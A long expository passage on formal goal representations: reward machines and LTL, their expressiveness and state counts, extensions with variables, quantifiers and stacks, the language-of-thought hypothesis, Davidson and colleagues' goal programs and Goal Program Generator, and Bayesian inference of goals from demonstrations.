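The automaton keeps track of progress through the task, but a designer still has to assign rewards to turn it into a reward machine. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) lists several options: a reward only on completion, a reward for each new state, or rewards based on the distance to completion. In the ball game, giving one point for each new state restores the original scoring. Toro Icarte and colleagues favour letting people write goals in whatever formal language suits them and having software translate those goals into reward machines, so that learning algorithms have to support only one format.

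LTL is often used for traces that never end. The formula $\Box \Diamond w$, "always eventually visit the window", requires a robot to keep returning to the window forever. No finite part of a trace can show whether the robot has succeeded, so the automaton needs a test that covers the whole infinite trace, such as whether it passes through a marked state infinitely often. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) explains that most methods combine such an automaton with the environment and then construct a reward. It is hard to choose a reward for which the policy with the highest return is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. According to Shao, earlier methods that guarantee this need a lot of experience, and it is unclear how to set their key parameters.

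### Which can express more

Some authors rank LTL strictly above reward machines, while Subramani and colleagues rank neither above the other. They disagree because their definitions differ, in particular on whether traces are infinite and whether the goal has to produce numbers.

Subramani and colleagues allow both infinite traces and numerical rewards, so each language has an advantage. LTL can express goals such as "eventually press the button", and reward machines can express degrees of success in deterministic environments. If every goal is a yes-or-no condition on an infinite trace, reward machines lose their advantage and LTL looks more expressive.

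When traces are finite and goals are yes-or-no conditions, reward machines can express more than LTL. The procedure above turns every formula into a machine, but some machines have no equivalent formula. For example, a machine with two states can track whether the red ball has landed an even number of times, and no LTL formula can express that condition. Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025) assume this setting in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* when they list variants of LTL among the languages that a reward machine can encode. In a game that ends, like the one with the balls, traces are finite, so LTL's main advantage is that a formula can be much shorter than its automaton.

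### Thirty-two states for five balls

A machine for $n$ balls needs $2^n$ states, one for each set of balls that may have scored. Two balls take four states, five take 32, and ten take 1,024. No smaller machine works. Any two of these sets differ by at least one ball, and if that ball lands next, the reward is 0 in one case and 1 in the other, so each set needs its own state.

The machine needs many states because it has to track which balls have scored. If five landings were enough regardless of which balls landed, six states would do, one for each count from 0 to 5. But a finite machine cannot count without an upper limit, and Toro Icarte and colleagues give counting visits to a state as an example of what reward machines cannot do. If a ball had to stay in the bin after scoring, the state of the room would show which balls had scored, and the reward would be Markov without extra memory.

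The number of states also affects learning. Levina and colleagues note that an agent with $N$ subtasks may have to explore up to $N!$ orders to find the best one, which is 120 for five balls and more than 3.6 million for ten. With counterfactual experience, the agent would use each throw to update the other states too, but with ten balls it would have to update up to 1,023 states after every step.

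### Variables, quantifiers and stacks

Several extensions make machines shorter to write. Levina and colleagues first add numeric variables. Their numeric machine for the delivery task tracks how many boxes remain and has the same few states however many boxes there are. But the agent cannot learn from it directly, because a single machine state stands for many stages of the task, so software first has to expand it into an ordinary machine of exponential size. A numeric machine for the ball game would also need another component to record which balls have already landed, because the number of unscored balls should go down only when a ball lands for the first time.

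*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) adds variables to event descriptions. In its test, the agent observes a number $N$ once instead of observing the same event $N$ times. With the resulting machines, the agent learned the task for every value of $N$ tested, while automata with counters could handle only a range fixed in advance. Within that range, the agent learned faster with the new machines than with counter automata and ordinary Q-learning, but slower than with counter automata and counterfactual experience.

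*FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) labels transitions with first-order logic, which can refer to "all" or "some" objects of a kind. "Visit all yellow checkpoints" becomes a single transition, whereas an ordinary reward machine needs a state for each set of checkpoints already visited. The agent must still track which checkpoints it has visited for the reward to be Markov, so *FORM* adds one bit to the agent's state for each yellow checkpoint, and $n$ checkpoints still give $2^n$ combinations. For the ball game, "all balls have landed" would also be a single transition, but a reward on it would come only after the last ball, not one point at a time.

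The shorter form helps when the machine must be learned from traces. In one of Ardon and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to visit any blue checkpoint, then all yellow ones, then checkpoint 7, then the goal. Their method found the right machine, but a method for ordinary machines ran out of time, even though the machine it had to find needed only two more states and twice as many transitions.

Varricchione and colleagues give the reward machine a stack, a memory in which it can read and remove only the most recent entry. This suits tasks in which the agent has to retrace its steps, such as their maze, where it looks for a treasure and then returns by the same route. On the way in, the machine puts each move on the stack. On the way back, it checks that the agent makes the opposite of the top move, then removes that move from the stack. A finite-state machine without a stack cannot do this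 for routes of unlimited length.

How much harder the stack makes learning depends on how much of it the policy can use. After ten moves in four possible directions, the stack can hold any of $4^{10}$ sequences, or just over a million. If the policy sees only the top entry, it has at most five cases to distinguish, including an empty stack. That is enough in the maze, because the top entry alone determines the next move back. An agent that saw only the top entry learned the task in mazes of 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 cells, while one that saw the whole stack learned it only in the 5×5 maze. An agent using an automaton with counters also learned only the 5×5 maze, probably because it had to encode the route as an enormous number and ran into the time limit. Adding counterfactual experience made the counter agent perform worse, since there were exponentially many counter values to update. Varricchione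 and colleagues leave a version of counterfactual experience for stacks to future work.

A stack doesn't suit the ball game, because the machine would have to remove newer entries to find out whether an older ball had scored. But a stack works in the maze because most decisions need only a small part of the memory, and that is also true of the ball game. How to throw the red ball from the rug doesn't depend on whether the green one has scored. Levina and colleagues build on this in coupled reward machines, where the agent learns one policy for each subtask and, separately, which subtask to do next. In their example with two boxes, the agent estimates that it will need 12 steps if it starts with the first box and 10 if it starts with the second, so it starts with the second. When the estimates are stored in tables, the method still guarantees an optimal policy, and it scaled better than the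 alternatives in four test domains. Five balls would still give 80 combinations of the balls that remain and the one to throw next, but each combination would need only one estimate of the steps left, and the agent would have only five kinds of throw to learn.

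## Programs for the goals that people invent

Reward machines and temporal logic are tools for giving goals to machines, and their usefulness doesn't depend on how people represent goals. But some philosophers and psychologists have long argued that human thought is structured much like a formal language. If so, people's goals may resemble programs even before anyone translates them into code.

### A language for thinking

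According to the language of thought hypothesis, people think in a mental language, often called Mentalese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* traces the idea to medieval philosophers such as William of Ockham. The philosopher Jerry Fodor revived it in 1975.

In Fodor's account, having a belief, a desire or an intention means standing in a certain relation to a mental sentence. Philosophers often describe these relations as boxes. Someone who believes that the bin is on the bed has a sentence with that meaning in her belief box, and someone who intends the bin to be on the bed has the same sentence in her intention box. Mental sentences are also compositional, so the meaning of a complex sentence follows from the meanings of its parts and how they are combined.

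Fodor held that complex mental sentences literally contain simpler ones as parts. If a player intends to put the bin on the bed and throw a ball into it, the mental sentence that expresses her intention contains the sentence that would express an intention only to move the bin. Most supporters of this view add that mental sentences have logical structure, with equivalents of "and", "not", "if" and "some".

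Cognitive scientists have since built computer models in which a concept is a short program. In a 2008 model by Noah Goodman and colleagues, a grammar generates logical rules for sorting objects into categories, and the learner prefers simple rules that fit the examples. In 2012, Steven Piantadosi and colleagues used programs to model how children learn number words. Their model starts with programs that handle only the first few numbers, then switches to a recursive one that works for the whole counting list. *The Child as Hacker* (2020), by Joshua Rule and colleagues, compares learning in general to programming, where a good change can make code faster or easier to reuse as well as more accurate.

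Applied to goals, the hypothesis predicts that people build new goals mostly from parts they already use in other goals. Someone who can form the goals of throwing a ball into a bin and stacking a block on a desk should also be able to form the goal of throwing a block onto a desk. If concepts are programs, people should also think of goals with short programs more often, and learn them faster, than goals with long ones, other things being equal.

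### Ninety-eight games in a simulated bedroom

Testing such predictions requires a collection of goals that people made up themselves, and psychologists had few ways to collect them. *Creativity, Compositionality, and Common Sense in Human Goal Generation* (Davidson, Gureckis and Lake, 2022) reported early progress with games that people invented in a simulation of a child's bedroom. Davidson and colleagues published the full study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

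Participants joined online and, after a tutorial, explored one of three versions of the room until they had a game ready. The versions had the same structure but different amounts of toys and other objects. The game had to be for one player, use only the space and objects in the room, and include a scoring system. In separate text boxes, participants described the rules of play, the scoring and, optionally, how to prepare the room. They also estimated how difficult the game was and how many points they would get, and then had a chance to play and revise it. The software recorded their actions throughout, producing 382 traces.

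The researchers excluded eight games that broke the rules and six duplicates. They also excluded six games that were unclear or incomplete and two that they considered too complex to model, which left 98 games. The dataset therefore lacks some of the goals that would have been hardest to write as programs.

### The parts of a goal program

The researchers translated the games by hand. They started from the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes planning problems to software, and departed from it when participants' games contained something that had no clear equivalent in PDDL. In the resulting goal language, the ball game looks like this:

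```
(define (game ball-game) (:domain bedroom)
  (:setup
    (exists (?h - hexagonal_bin)
      (game-conserved (on bed ?h))))
  (:constraints
    (preference throwInBin
      (exists (?b - ball ?h - hexagonal_bin)
        (then
          (once (agent_holds ?b))
          (hold (and (not (agent_holds ?b)) (in_motion ?b)))
          (once (and (not (in_motion ?b)) (in ?h ?b)))))))
  (:scoring
    (count-once-per-objects throwInBin)))
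```

Each operation's name comes first inside its parentheses, and words starting with a question mark are variables. Containers and surfaces come before the things in or on them, so `(in ?h ?b)` means that ball `?b` is in bin `?h`.

The optional setup section describes how the player has to prepare the room. A `game-conserved` condition, such as the bin being on the bed, has to stay true during play. If the balls start on the desk, that condition is `game-optional` and may stop being true, because the player has to pick them up to throw them.

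The `:constraints` section contains one or more preferences, each of which describes a pattern of play. Here `exists` means that any ball and any bin can complete the pattern. The operator `then` lists conditions that have to hold one after another, without a gap:

- `once`: the condition holds in a single state.
- `hold`: the condition holds in every state between the previous condition and the next one.
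- `hold-while`: like `hold`, but one or more other things also have to happen in the meantime. A game in which the ball must bounce off a wall on its way to the bin would use this operator.

In the ball game, the player holds a ball, the ball moves freely, and it comes to rest in the bin. Dropping a ball from just above the bin would also count. One preference from the dataset makes the throw harder by adding one predicate, `(on rug agent)`, to the first `once`, which requires the player to stand on the rug.

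A preference can use `at-end` instead of `then`, which checks only the final state of the game. In one example, an object has to end up in the top drawer with the drawer closed. Reinforcement learning research often uses goals of this type, where success means reaching a particular state.

Davidson and colleagues also translate the temporal operators into LTL, although they found `then` more convenient to write. If $h$ means that the player holds the ball, $m$ that the ball is moving and $i$ that it is in the bin, a successful throw is

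$$h \wedge \bigcirc\big((\neg h \wedge m)\;\mathcal{U}\;(\neg m \wedge i)\big)$$

This formula is true in the last state where the player holds the ball before a successful throw. It doesn't count throws, so the program needs a separate scoring section.

The scoring section combines counts using arithmetic, so a game can give two points for one kind of throw and deduct a point for another. Some of the language's eight counting operators depend on where objects are. For instance, `count-unique-positions` counts a pattern again only if the objects are in a new place.

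An optional `:terminal` section ends the game when the time, the score or a count reaches a limit. Adding `(:terminal (>= (total-score) 2))` would end the ball game at two points. Without this section, the game ends when the player decides to stop.

### Running the program

The table below shows which condition the interpreter matches to each state of a short trace. The bin is on the bed throughout. The player throws the red ball into it twice and the blue ball once.

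| State | What happens | Matching condition | Balls that have scored | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The player holds the red ball | first `once` | none | 0 |
| 2 | The red ball flies | `hold` | none | 0 |
| 3 | The red ball rests in the bin | last `once` | red | 1 |
| 4 | The player holds the red ball again | first `once` | red | 1 |
| 5 | The red ball flies | `hold` | red | 1 |
| 6 | The red ball rests in the bin | last `once` | red | 1 |
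| 7 | The player holds the blue ball | first `once` | red | 1 |
| 8 | The blue ball flies | `hold` | red | 1 |
| 9 | The blue ball rests in the bin | last `once` | red, blue | 2 |

If the blue ball had landed on the floor in state 9, neither `hold` nor the last `once` would have matched. That attempt would have failed, and the player would have had to pick up the ball and start again.

The operator `count-once-per-objects` awards a point only when a new combination of objects completes the pattern, so the red ball's second landing doesn't add to the score. The same trace would score 3 with `count`, which awards a point for each successful throw, and 1 with `count-once`, which checks only whether the pattern occurred.

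This single operator replaces the reward machine's separate state for each set of balls, and the program stays the same however many balls there are. This makes the goal much shorter to write, but evaluating it takes no less memory, because the interpreter still has to keep a list of the balls that have scored. The interpreter also has to track whether a moving ball came from the player's hand, since a ball that another ball knocks into the bin earns nothing. In the reward machine, the labelling function did this tracking.

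Small details of the program can change how the game is scored. The preference includes both a ball and a bin, so the operator counts each distinct ball-bin pair. In a room with two bins, the same ball could score once in each. To give one point per ball, a programmer could introduce the ball in an outer `forall` and use `count-once-per-external-objects`, which ignores the choice of bin.

Scoring rules can also compare counts that have no upper limit, which no finite automaton can do. For example, a game could award a bonus if the player makes more successful throws with dodgeballs than with golf balls.

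### Common parts and rare ones

Davidson and colleagues used the interpreter to check their translations against what participants did in the room. Of the 249 components (setup conditions and preferences) in the 98 programs, 226 were each satisfied by at least one participant. Of the other 23 components, 11 were difficult but possible to satisfy, and 12 used rare conditions that the interpreter didn't support. Of the 98 participants, 86 satisfied at least one component of their own game, and 56 satisfied all of them.

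Satisfying a single component is weak evidence that a translation is right, because almost anyone who plays with the balls will complete a simple throw. Satisfying every component is better evidence, but the 42 participants who didn't may have failed at their own game, or not tried very hard because they weren't paid extra to play it.

To measure reuse, the researchers split the programs into structures, each made of a temporal operator and the condition inside it. They left out the identity of the objects, so "the player holds a ball" and "the player holds a block" count as the same structure. They found 126 different structures. The five most common account for 47.5% of all occurrences, and the top three make up the simple throw in the ball game. Another 58 account for 40.5%. The remaining 63, half of the total, appear only once each.

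The most common structure, in which an object moves while nobody holds it, occurs 62 times, while 63 others occur only once each. People seem to rely heavily on a few familiar parts and occasionally add an unusual one. In one game, for example, the player must throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. This preference contains two structures that appear nowhere else in the dataset.

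This pattern fits the prediction about reuse, but the exact percentages depend on the goal language. If the language had a single primitive for "throw", the three structures in a simple throw would merge into one or two, and the share of the top five would change. The room also encouraged reuse because it had several balls and an obvious target.

Davidson and colleagues take the single-use structures as evidence of creativity, but a long tail of rare items is weak evidence by itself, since about half of the different words in an ordinary text typically appear only once too. Some of these structures would probably recur in a larger sample. Counting structures also misses the novelty of a game that combines common parts in a way nobody else thought of.

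Participants avoided many goals that the language allows. They mostly threw balls and stacked blocks. A few threw blocks, but none stacked balls or threw the laptop or the chair. One participant specified that a large beach ball should land on the bin, because the ball was too big to fit inside. The grammar would accept a game of stacking balls, or even of putting a bin inside a ball. Compositional structure can explain how people form so many goals, but explaining which ones they choose requires knowledge of the physical world. The researchers had to add this knowledge separately to their model for generating new games.

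### Whether people think in such programs

Davidson and colleagues describe their language as a "proposed mental language of goal programs", which is a claim about the mind as well as about notation. The dataset supports this claim less well than the practical claim that programs can describe many of the games people invent.

Some of the structure came from the instructions. Participants had to include a scoring system, so every goal in the dataset produces a score. The questionnaire had separate boxes for preparation, play and scoring, and the goal language has a section for each. Davidson and colleagues point out that any goal can have a score if achieving it earns a reward, but for a goal like building a toy truck, such a score adds nothing to the description of the truck.

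The researchers also chose the primitives. One predicate, `rug_color_under`, checks the colour of the rug beneath an object. It helped translate a few games, but anyone's mental language is unlikely to have a basic word for it. A better theory would build it from the concepts of colour and position, which would make the programs for those games longer and might change which games look simple.

The programs might also reflect the structure of English more than the structure of thought, because they were translated from participants' English descriptions of their games. English is itself compositional, so even people who thought about their games in pictures would have had to describe them in sentences with reusable parts.

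Even if a program accurately describes a person's goal, that doesn't show that the person's mind contains the program. The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised this objection to Fodor with the example of a programmer who said that a rival's chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark helped to predict the program's moves, although nothing in the program represented such a rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor replied that a rule needs an explicit representation only if the thinker consults it.

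By this standard, some parts of a game are better candidates for mental sentences than others. A player choosing between the red ball and the blue one probably consults the rule that each ball scores only once. Nobody needs to consult a rule against stacking balls, even though all 98 games conform to it.

Thought can also be compositional without having the logical structure of a language. Some philosophers and psychologists propose that people think in image-like representations or mental maps, whose meaning depends on their parts and how these are arranged. A player could picture the bin on the bed and the path of the ball without forming a sentence about either. But images and maps don't easily express "not" and "or", because the negation of a map isn't another map. In the game with the block and the desk, a player can easily picture one throw that breaks nothing, but it is hard to see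 how an image could express the general requirement that nothing break.

Many cognitive scientists therefore accept that the mind represents information in several formats. Fodor himself suggested that mental images exist alongside mental sentences. A program might then be a good model of how a player represents the scoring rule but a poor model of how she represents the throw.

Better evidence would come from observing how people use goals, including whether they learn more easily from goals with short descriptions. *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2025) tested something close to this. Participants learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of six pictures. In some blocks of trials, correct answers earned points. In others, a correct answer produced a "goal" image and a wrong one a "nongoal" image.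 Each of these trials began by showing participants which image was which.

In the first experiment, with 54 participants, learning got worse as blocks went from one pair of goal and nongoal images to four. Only one pair mattered on any given trial, and participants recognized the goal images about equally well in all conditions. The extra pairs therefore seem to have interfered with learning which key to press.

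The second experiment, with 51 participants, used geometric figures that varied in shape, colour and fill. In some blocks a single feature was enough to identify a goal, while in others participants had to consider all three. They learned better when one feature was enough, even though both kinds of block had the same number of goal images, shown at the same frequencies. Molinaro and Collins propose that with practice people compress a set of goals into a simple rule, which then takes little effort to apply.

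This fits the prediction that goals with short programs are easier to learn, but a program's length depends on the language it is written in. The harder blocks used a category that psychologists call type VI. In the standard version, three properties matter, such as being purple, square and filled, and a figure belongs to the category if it has an odd number of them. A language with a primitive for "odd" could express this rule almost as briefly as "purple". If people do think in programs, the result suggests that they don't have this primitive readily available.

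However, the experiments don't show that the compressed rule is a program. Molinaro and Collins take no position on how the brain compresses goals, but they mention attention to relevant features and judgements of similarity as possible mechanisms. Participants who responded faster to goal images also tended to learn better, but this is only a correlation. The participants were university students, and the experimenters assigned them simple goals.

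Compression also makes the 98 games harder to interpret. A player may start with the rule she wrote in the text box and later find an easier one. In the ball game, she could leave each ball in the bin after it scores and throw whatever is left. The original program would still give the correct score, but it would poorly describe what she has in mind while playing.

Davidson and colleagues assume that their translations lose some of what participants meant, and they don't claim to explain every difference between people's goals. Not every goal is equivalent to a game, but they expect the approach to work for other kinds of goals, such as finding the light switch in an unfamiliar flat without bumping into anything. Each new domain would need changes to the goal language. Two listeners may understand the same description differently, so a goal in ordinary words may not correspond to a single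 program. For such cases, and for abstract goals like doing well in school, they suggest using a probability distribution over programs or programs with random elements.

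## Generating new goals and inferring goals from behaviour

The grammar for the bedroom games permits many games that nobody would want to play. To produce new games that a person might plausibly invent, Davidson and colleagues built the Goal Program Generator, which scores programs on how human-like they look and searches for ones that score well. A sense of which goals are plausible also helps an observer infer someone's goal from their behaviour.

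### Scoring programs against damaged copies

The score, which Davidson and colleagues call fitness, is a weighted sum:

$$f(g) = \theta \cdot \phi(g)$$

Here $\phi(g)$ lists 89 features of the program $g$, each between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ contains a weight for each feature. Most features come directly from the program's text. Examples are the program's size, whether it uses every variable it introduces, and whether its preferences involve the same objects. Five features measure how closely the program's sequences of symbols resemble those in the 98 human games. Two more use the recordings of participants' play to measure what share of the program's conditions someone satisfied.

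The weights come from comparing human games with damaged copies. To make a copy, the software picks a random node in the program's syntax tree, deletes everything below it and fills the gap with random material that the grammar allows. In the game of throwing balls into a bin on the bed, it might replace `(in ?h ?b)` with `(in ?b ?b)`, so that the ball has to land inside itself. The researchers made 1,024 copies of each game, or 100,352 in all. For a human game $g^+$ and $K$ damaged copies $g^-_k$, training then minimizes the loss

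$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{f(g^+)}}{e^{f(g^+)} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f(g^-_k)}}$$

With a single damaged copy, the loss is 0.69 if the copy and the human game have the same fitness, 0.31 if the human game's fitness is higher by 1, and 0.007 if it is higher by 5. Training therefore depends mostly on copies that are hard to tell from the original, and little on those that already score far below it.

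The researchers refined the features by hand, adding some to catch flaws in the damaged copies with the highest fitness and dropping features that had little weight. The largest weight listed in Davidson and colleagues' preprint is for a program's overall resemblance to the symbol sequences of the human games, so "human-like" here largely means "written like one of these 98 games".

### One winner for each kind of game

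The generator uses MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that sorts programs into a grid of types and keeps the fittest program in each cell. Searching only for the highest fitness would probably return many versions of the same simple throwing game. A game's cell depends on whether it has a setup section, how many preferences it contains (from one to four), and what kinds of preference they are. To define the kinds, the researchers chose nine example preferences from the human games, such as dropping a ball into a bin or leaving an object in a closed drawer. Preferences that resemble none of the nine form a tenth kind.

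A game with one preference can be in any of 20 cells, because there are 10 kinds of preference and the game may or may not have a setup. Two preferences allow 55 combinations of kinds, which gives 110 cells. Games with three preferences add 440 cells and games with four add 1,430, for a total of 2,000. The game with the bin on the bed has a setup and one preference. That preference is closest to the example of dropping a ball into a bin from beside it, because the two use nearly the same predicates and objects.

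The search starts with 1,024 random programs from the grammar, so human games influence it only through the fitness function and the choice of cells. It then repeats four steps about 6.1 million times:

1. Pick a random program from the grid.
2. Change it, for example by regrowing a part, deleting a part, or exchanging parts with another program.
3. Compute the new program's cell and fitness.
4. Keep the new program if its cell is empty or if it is fitter than the program already there.

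A second grid holds programs that fail at least one of 21 basic checks, such as whether every preference affects the score or the end of the game. These programs never count as output, but some are only a few changes away from a good game.

The search filled 95% of the cells within a tenth of its running time. Of the 2,000 final programs, 1,889 were fitter than the least fit human game, and exactly half were fitter than the median human game. These results confirm that the search works, but they provide little evidence about the games themselves, because the search maximized fitness.

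The human games occupy only 47 cells. Davidson and colleagues call a generated game matched if at least one human game shares its cell, and unmatched otherwise. In one matched game, the player has 30 seconds to throw dodgeballs onto the top shelf. The human game in the same cell is to bounce a ball off a wall and catch it, so games that share a cell can still be quite different. In one unmatched game, the player is supposed to stack blocks and throw golf balls into a bin, but loses four points for each golf ball that lands there, so it is better not to throw them.

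### A hundred raters

To test the generator, Davidson and colleagues asked 100 people to rate games without telling them which ones came from the generator. The analysis covered 30 human games, the 30 generated games from the same cells, and 30 unmatched games. Each person rated three games of each type in the analysis on seven five-point scales, which produced 892 sets of ratings after exclusions. The preprint gives these averages:

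| Rating | Human | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Fun to watch | 2.39 | 2.31 | 2.02 |
| Helpful for learning about the room | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.84 |
| Difficult (3 is about right) | 2.58 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

The main analysis, which allowed for differences between raters and between individual games, found no significant difference between human and matched games on any scale. Unmatched games scored significantly worse than either on understandability, both kinds of fun, and human-likeness.

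Davidson and colleagues describe the matched games as indistinguishable from human ones, which is a stronger claim than their data support. For human-likeness, human games score an estimated 0.20 higher than matched ones on the statistical model's underlying scale, with a standard error of 0.27, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.34 to 0.74. Human games lead unmatched ones by 1.40 on the same scale, so the true difference between human and matched games could be half that, zero, or slightly in the generator's favour. To show that the two are practically equal, the researchers would have had to set the largest negligible difference in advance, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit.

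The raters also disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, ranged from 0.02 for helpfulness to 0.23 for understandability, and was 0.15 for human-likeness. This much disagreement makes real differences harder to detect. But the ratings still separated the unmatched games from the rest, so a difference of that size between human and matched games would probably have shown up too.

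GPT-4, a language model, translated every program into plain English, including the human ones, and raters judged these translations instead of the participants' own words. The translation removed an obvious clue to who had written each game, but it may also have made the human games sound more mechanical, which could be why even they scored below the midpoint for human-likeness.

The generated games are at least not copies of the human games they were matched with. For each pair, the researchers checked which recorded stretches of play would satisfy part of the human game, the generated game, or both. Across pairs, a mean of about 35% satisfied both, and the median was 18%.

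The results for unmatched games, however, may be too favourable. The researchers started with 40 of these games and excluded the ten with the lowest fitness, so that differences in fitness wouldn't distort the comparison. Nearly 98% of the grid has no human game, and evidence that the generator can invent new kinds of goal would have to come from that part.

### High fitness, low creativity

When Davidson and colleagues added fitness to the statistical model, games with higher fitness were rated as easier to understand, more human-like and more fun to play, but less creative and less difficult. The games with the highest fitness are mostly simple ball throws. Training rewards features that separate human games from damaged copies, and common patterns do that better than rare ones. Short programs also have fewer places where something can go wrong. Maximizing fitness therefore pushes each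 cell of the grid towards its most typical game, and most of the variety comes from the grid itself, which the researchers designed.

The researchers also removed parts of the generator one at a time. The results got worse when they removed the two features based on recorded play, the features that check whether a game's parts belong together, or the exchange of parts between programs. Random sampling from the grammar did much worse than the full search, even with the same number of attempts. However, they judged these versions by fitness and an automatic estimate of feasibility, without human raters. The feasibility estimate uses the same recordings as the two features based on play, so, as expected, removing those features lowered it.

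Another version, trained on 78 of the games, did about as well as the full generator, even in the cells of the 20 games left out of training. This suggests that the fitness function can generalize beyond its training examples. The test wasn't fully independent of the held-out games, though, because this version used features the researchers had developed with the full dataset. They also report signs of overfitting.

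### Goals for self-directed agents

An autotelic agent sets its own goals. Researchers hope that practising many such goals will prepare the agent for tasks it has never seen. Davidson and colleagues list several existing sources of goals, including the positions of objects, short sentences (some from language models) and simple temporal formulas. They consider all of these impoverished compared with the goals people invent.

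The form of a proposed goal affects what an agent can do with it. A target position for the red ball is easy to check but can't express a rule such as "each ball scores only once". A language model could propose that rule in a sentence, and its general knowledge would help it avoid games like the one with the golf balls. Another component would then have to determine from the agent's behaviour whether the agent had followed the rule. A goal program does this itself once an interpreter can evaluate its predicates. Davidson and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using language models to help make the parts of a program fit together. An advantage of their hand-built features is that researchers can remove one and see what changes.

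An agent also needs a way to choose among goals, and human-likeness may be the wrong criterion. Suppose a robot lands 98% of its throws from one metre, has just improved from 20% to 35% at three metres, and never succeeds from behind the wardrobe. The three goals differ in one condition of the program and might have similar fitness, but the robot probably has most to learn at three metres. Davidson and colleagues mention several objectives that a future generator could add to fitness, including learning progress, curiosity and novelty.

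In *Modeling Goal Selection with Program Synthesis*, Byers, Zhao and Niv address how an agent chooses a goal when there are so many possible goal states that comparing them all takes a lot of computation. They define an optimal choice, then propose program induction (the automatic construction of programs) as a source of human-like priors that narrow the options. Their programs map to a state space and a reward function. The programs help an agent decide what is worth pursuing, so program induction comes at an earlier stage here than in the Goal Program Generator. The generator's evaluation ended with human ratings and did not test whether agents would learn more from its games than from simpler goals.

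### Six shots off the wall

Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Many methods fit a neural network to the behaviour, but the resulting reward estimate is hard to read and, according to Davidson and colleagues, can generalize poorly. A method that chooses among candidate goal programs instead produces a result that people can read.

Suppose a player launches a ball six times, and each time it bounces off a wall and lands in a bin. She may have wanted the ball to bounce, or she may only have wanted it in the bin. Bayes' rule compares the two goals:

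$$P(g \mid D) \;\propto\; P(g) \prod_{j=1}^{M} P(d_j \mid g)$$

The prior $P(g)$ is the plausibility of goal $g$ before the observer sees any demonstrations. $D$ is the set of $M$ demonstrations, and $P(d_j \mid g)$ is the probability that someone with goal $g$ would produce demonstration $d_j$.

Say that 1,000 possible shots reach the bin and 50 of them bounce first. If the player chooses at random among the shots that achieve her goal, each of the six shots has probability 1/1,000 under the goal "in the bin" and 1/50 under "in the bin after a bounce". Each demonstration thus favours the bounce by a factor of 20, and all six together by

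$$20^6 = 64{,}000{,}000$$

The program for the second goal is longer. If it takes ten more yes-or-no choices to write, and each choice halves the prior, its prior is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times smaller. The bounce goal is still ahead by 62,500 to 1. After a single demonstration, the simpler goal would have been ahead by about 51 to 1, and the bounce goal would have overtaken it at the third shot.

These large odds depend on the player choosing at random among successful shots. Suppose a player who only wants the ball in the bin still bounces it half the time, because bounces are fun or because a shelf blocks the easiest direct shots. Each of the 50 bounce shots then has probability 1/100 under the simpler goal. The factor per shot falls from 20 to 2, so six shots give a combined factor of only 64. After the penalty, the odds favour the simpler goal by 16 to 1.

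The formula also treats the six shots as independent, but a player who finds one shot that works may just repeat it. If the other five shots are copies of the first, all six provide about as much evidence as a single shot, and the simpler goal is again favoured by 51 to 1.

### Four hundred goals in a physics game

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, tried this kind of inference on goals that people invented. In their game, which resembles Angry Birds, a player sets the power and angle of a ball's launch, and the ball then travels among bins, conveyor belts, magnets and portals. Participants explored five levels, invented a goal for each, assigned points to different outcomes, and recorded at least six attempts. The researchers collected 394 goals and used a language model to draft translations of them into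 a simplified version of the earlier goal language, then checked and corrected the drafts.

The inference test used the 354 goals that had at least six demonstrations, two or more of them with a non-zero score. The researchers simulated all 36,000 possible shots (100 levels of power at 360 angles) and scored each shot with each goal's program. They then smoothed the scores, so that a shot right next to a successful one also got some credit, and used a softmax function to turn the smoothed scores into probabilities that grow exponentially with the score. These two steps prevent a single miss from ruling out the player's real goal.

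In each test, the researchers took two to eight goals from the same level and the demonstrations for one of them, then picked the goal that made the demonstrations most probable. Accuracy was well above chance for every number of candidates and, with four candidates, above chance in all ten versions of the levels. Davidson and colleagues still call the method a proof of concept that is far from perfect.

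A typical shot reveals little about the goal behind it. Their measure of fit, the average negative log-probability of a demonstrated shot under its own goal, was 9.76 for the goals used to tune the method and 9.61 for those held out. Choosing among 36,000 shots at random would give 10.49, assuming natural logarithms. Knowing the goal therefore made the demonstrated shot, on a geometric average, only a little more than twice as probable as it would be under random choice. The factor of 20 in the invented example is much larger. People missed often, and some goals gave points for a large share of the possible shots.

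The invented example also relies on the assumption that a longer program describes a narrower goal. In the physics game, programs with more preferences had a weak tendency to reward a larger proportion of shots (a correlation of 0.22), probably because people used the extra preferences for bonuses and minor objectives. For example, "ten points for the bin, two for each box you break" is longer than "ten points for the bin" but gives points for more shots.

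The method assumes that people try to score as highly as they can. But someone explaining a game might also show a poor shot on purpose, for instance to demonstrate a penalty for hitting a portal. The method would count that shot as evidence against the goal she is explaining.

### Coming up with candidates

The physics study gave every candidate goal the same prior, which is harmless when people invented all of the candidates. But an observer usually has no list of candidates, so learning a reward program from demonstrations means searching an unlimited space of programs. Davidson and colleagues leave this to future work. Two other projects address parts of the problem.

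*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which one person stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and an observer guesses the word. Any English word of three to eight letters is allowed, and the blocks in each round could spell between 145 and 807 words. The paper's model generates a few words after each move that would complete the letters stacked so far, weights each candidate by how well it explains the moves, and keeps a small sample, so it never evaluates the whole list.

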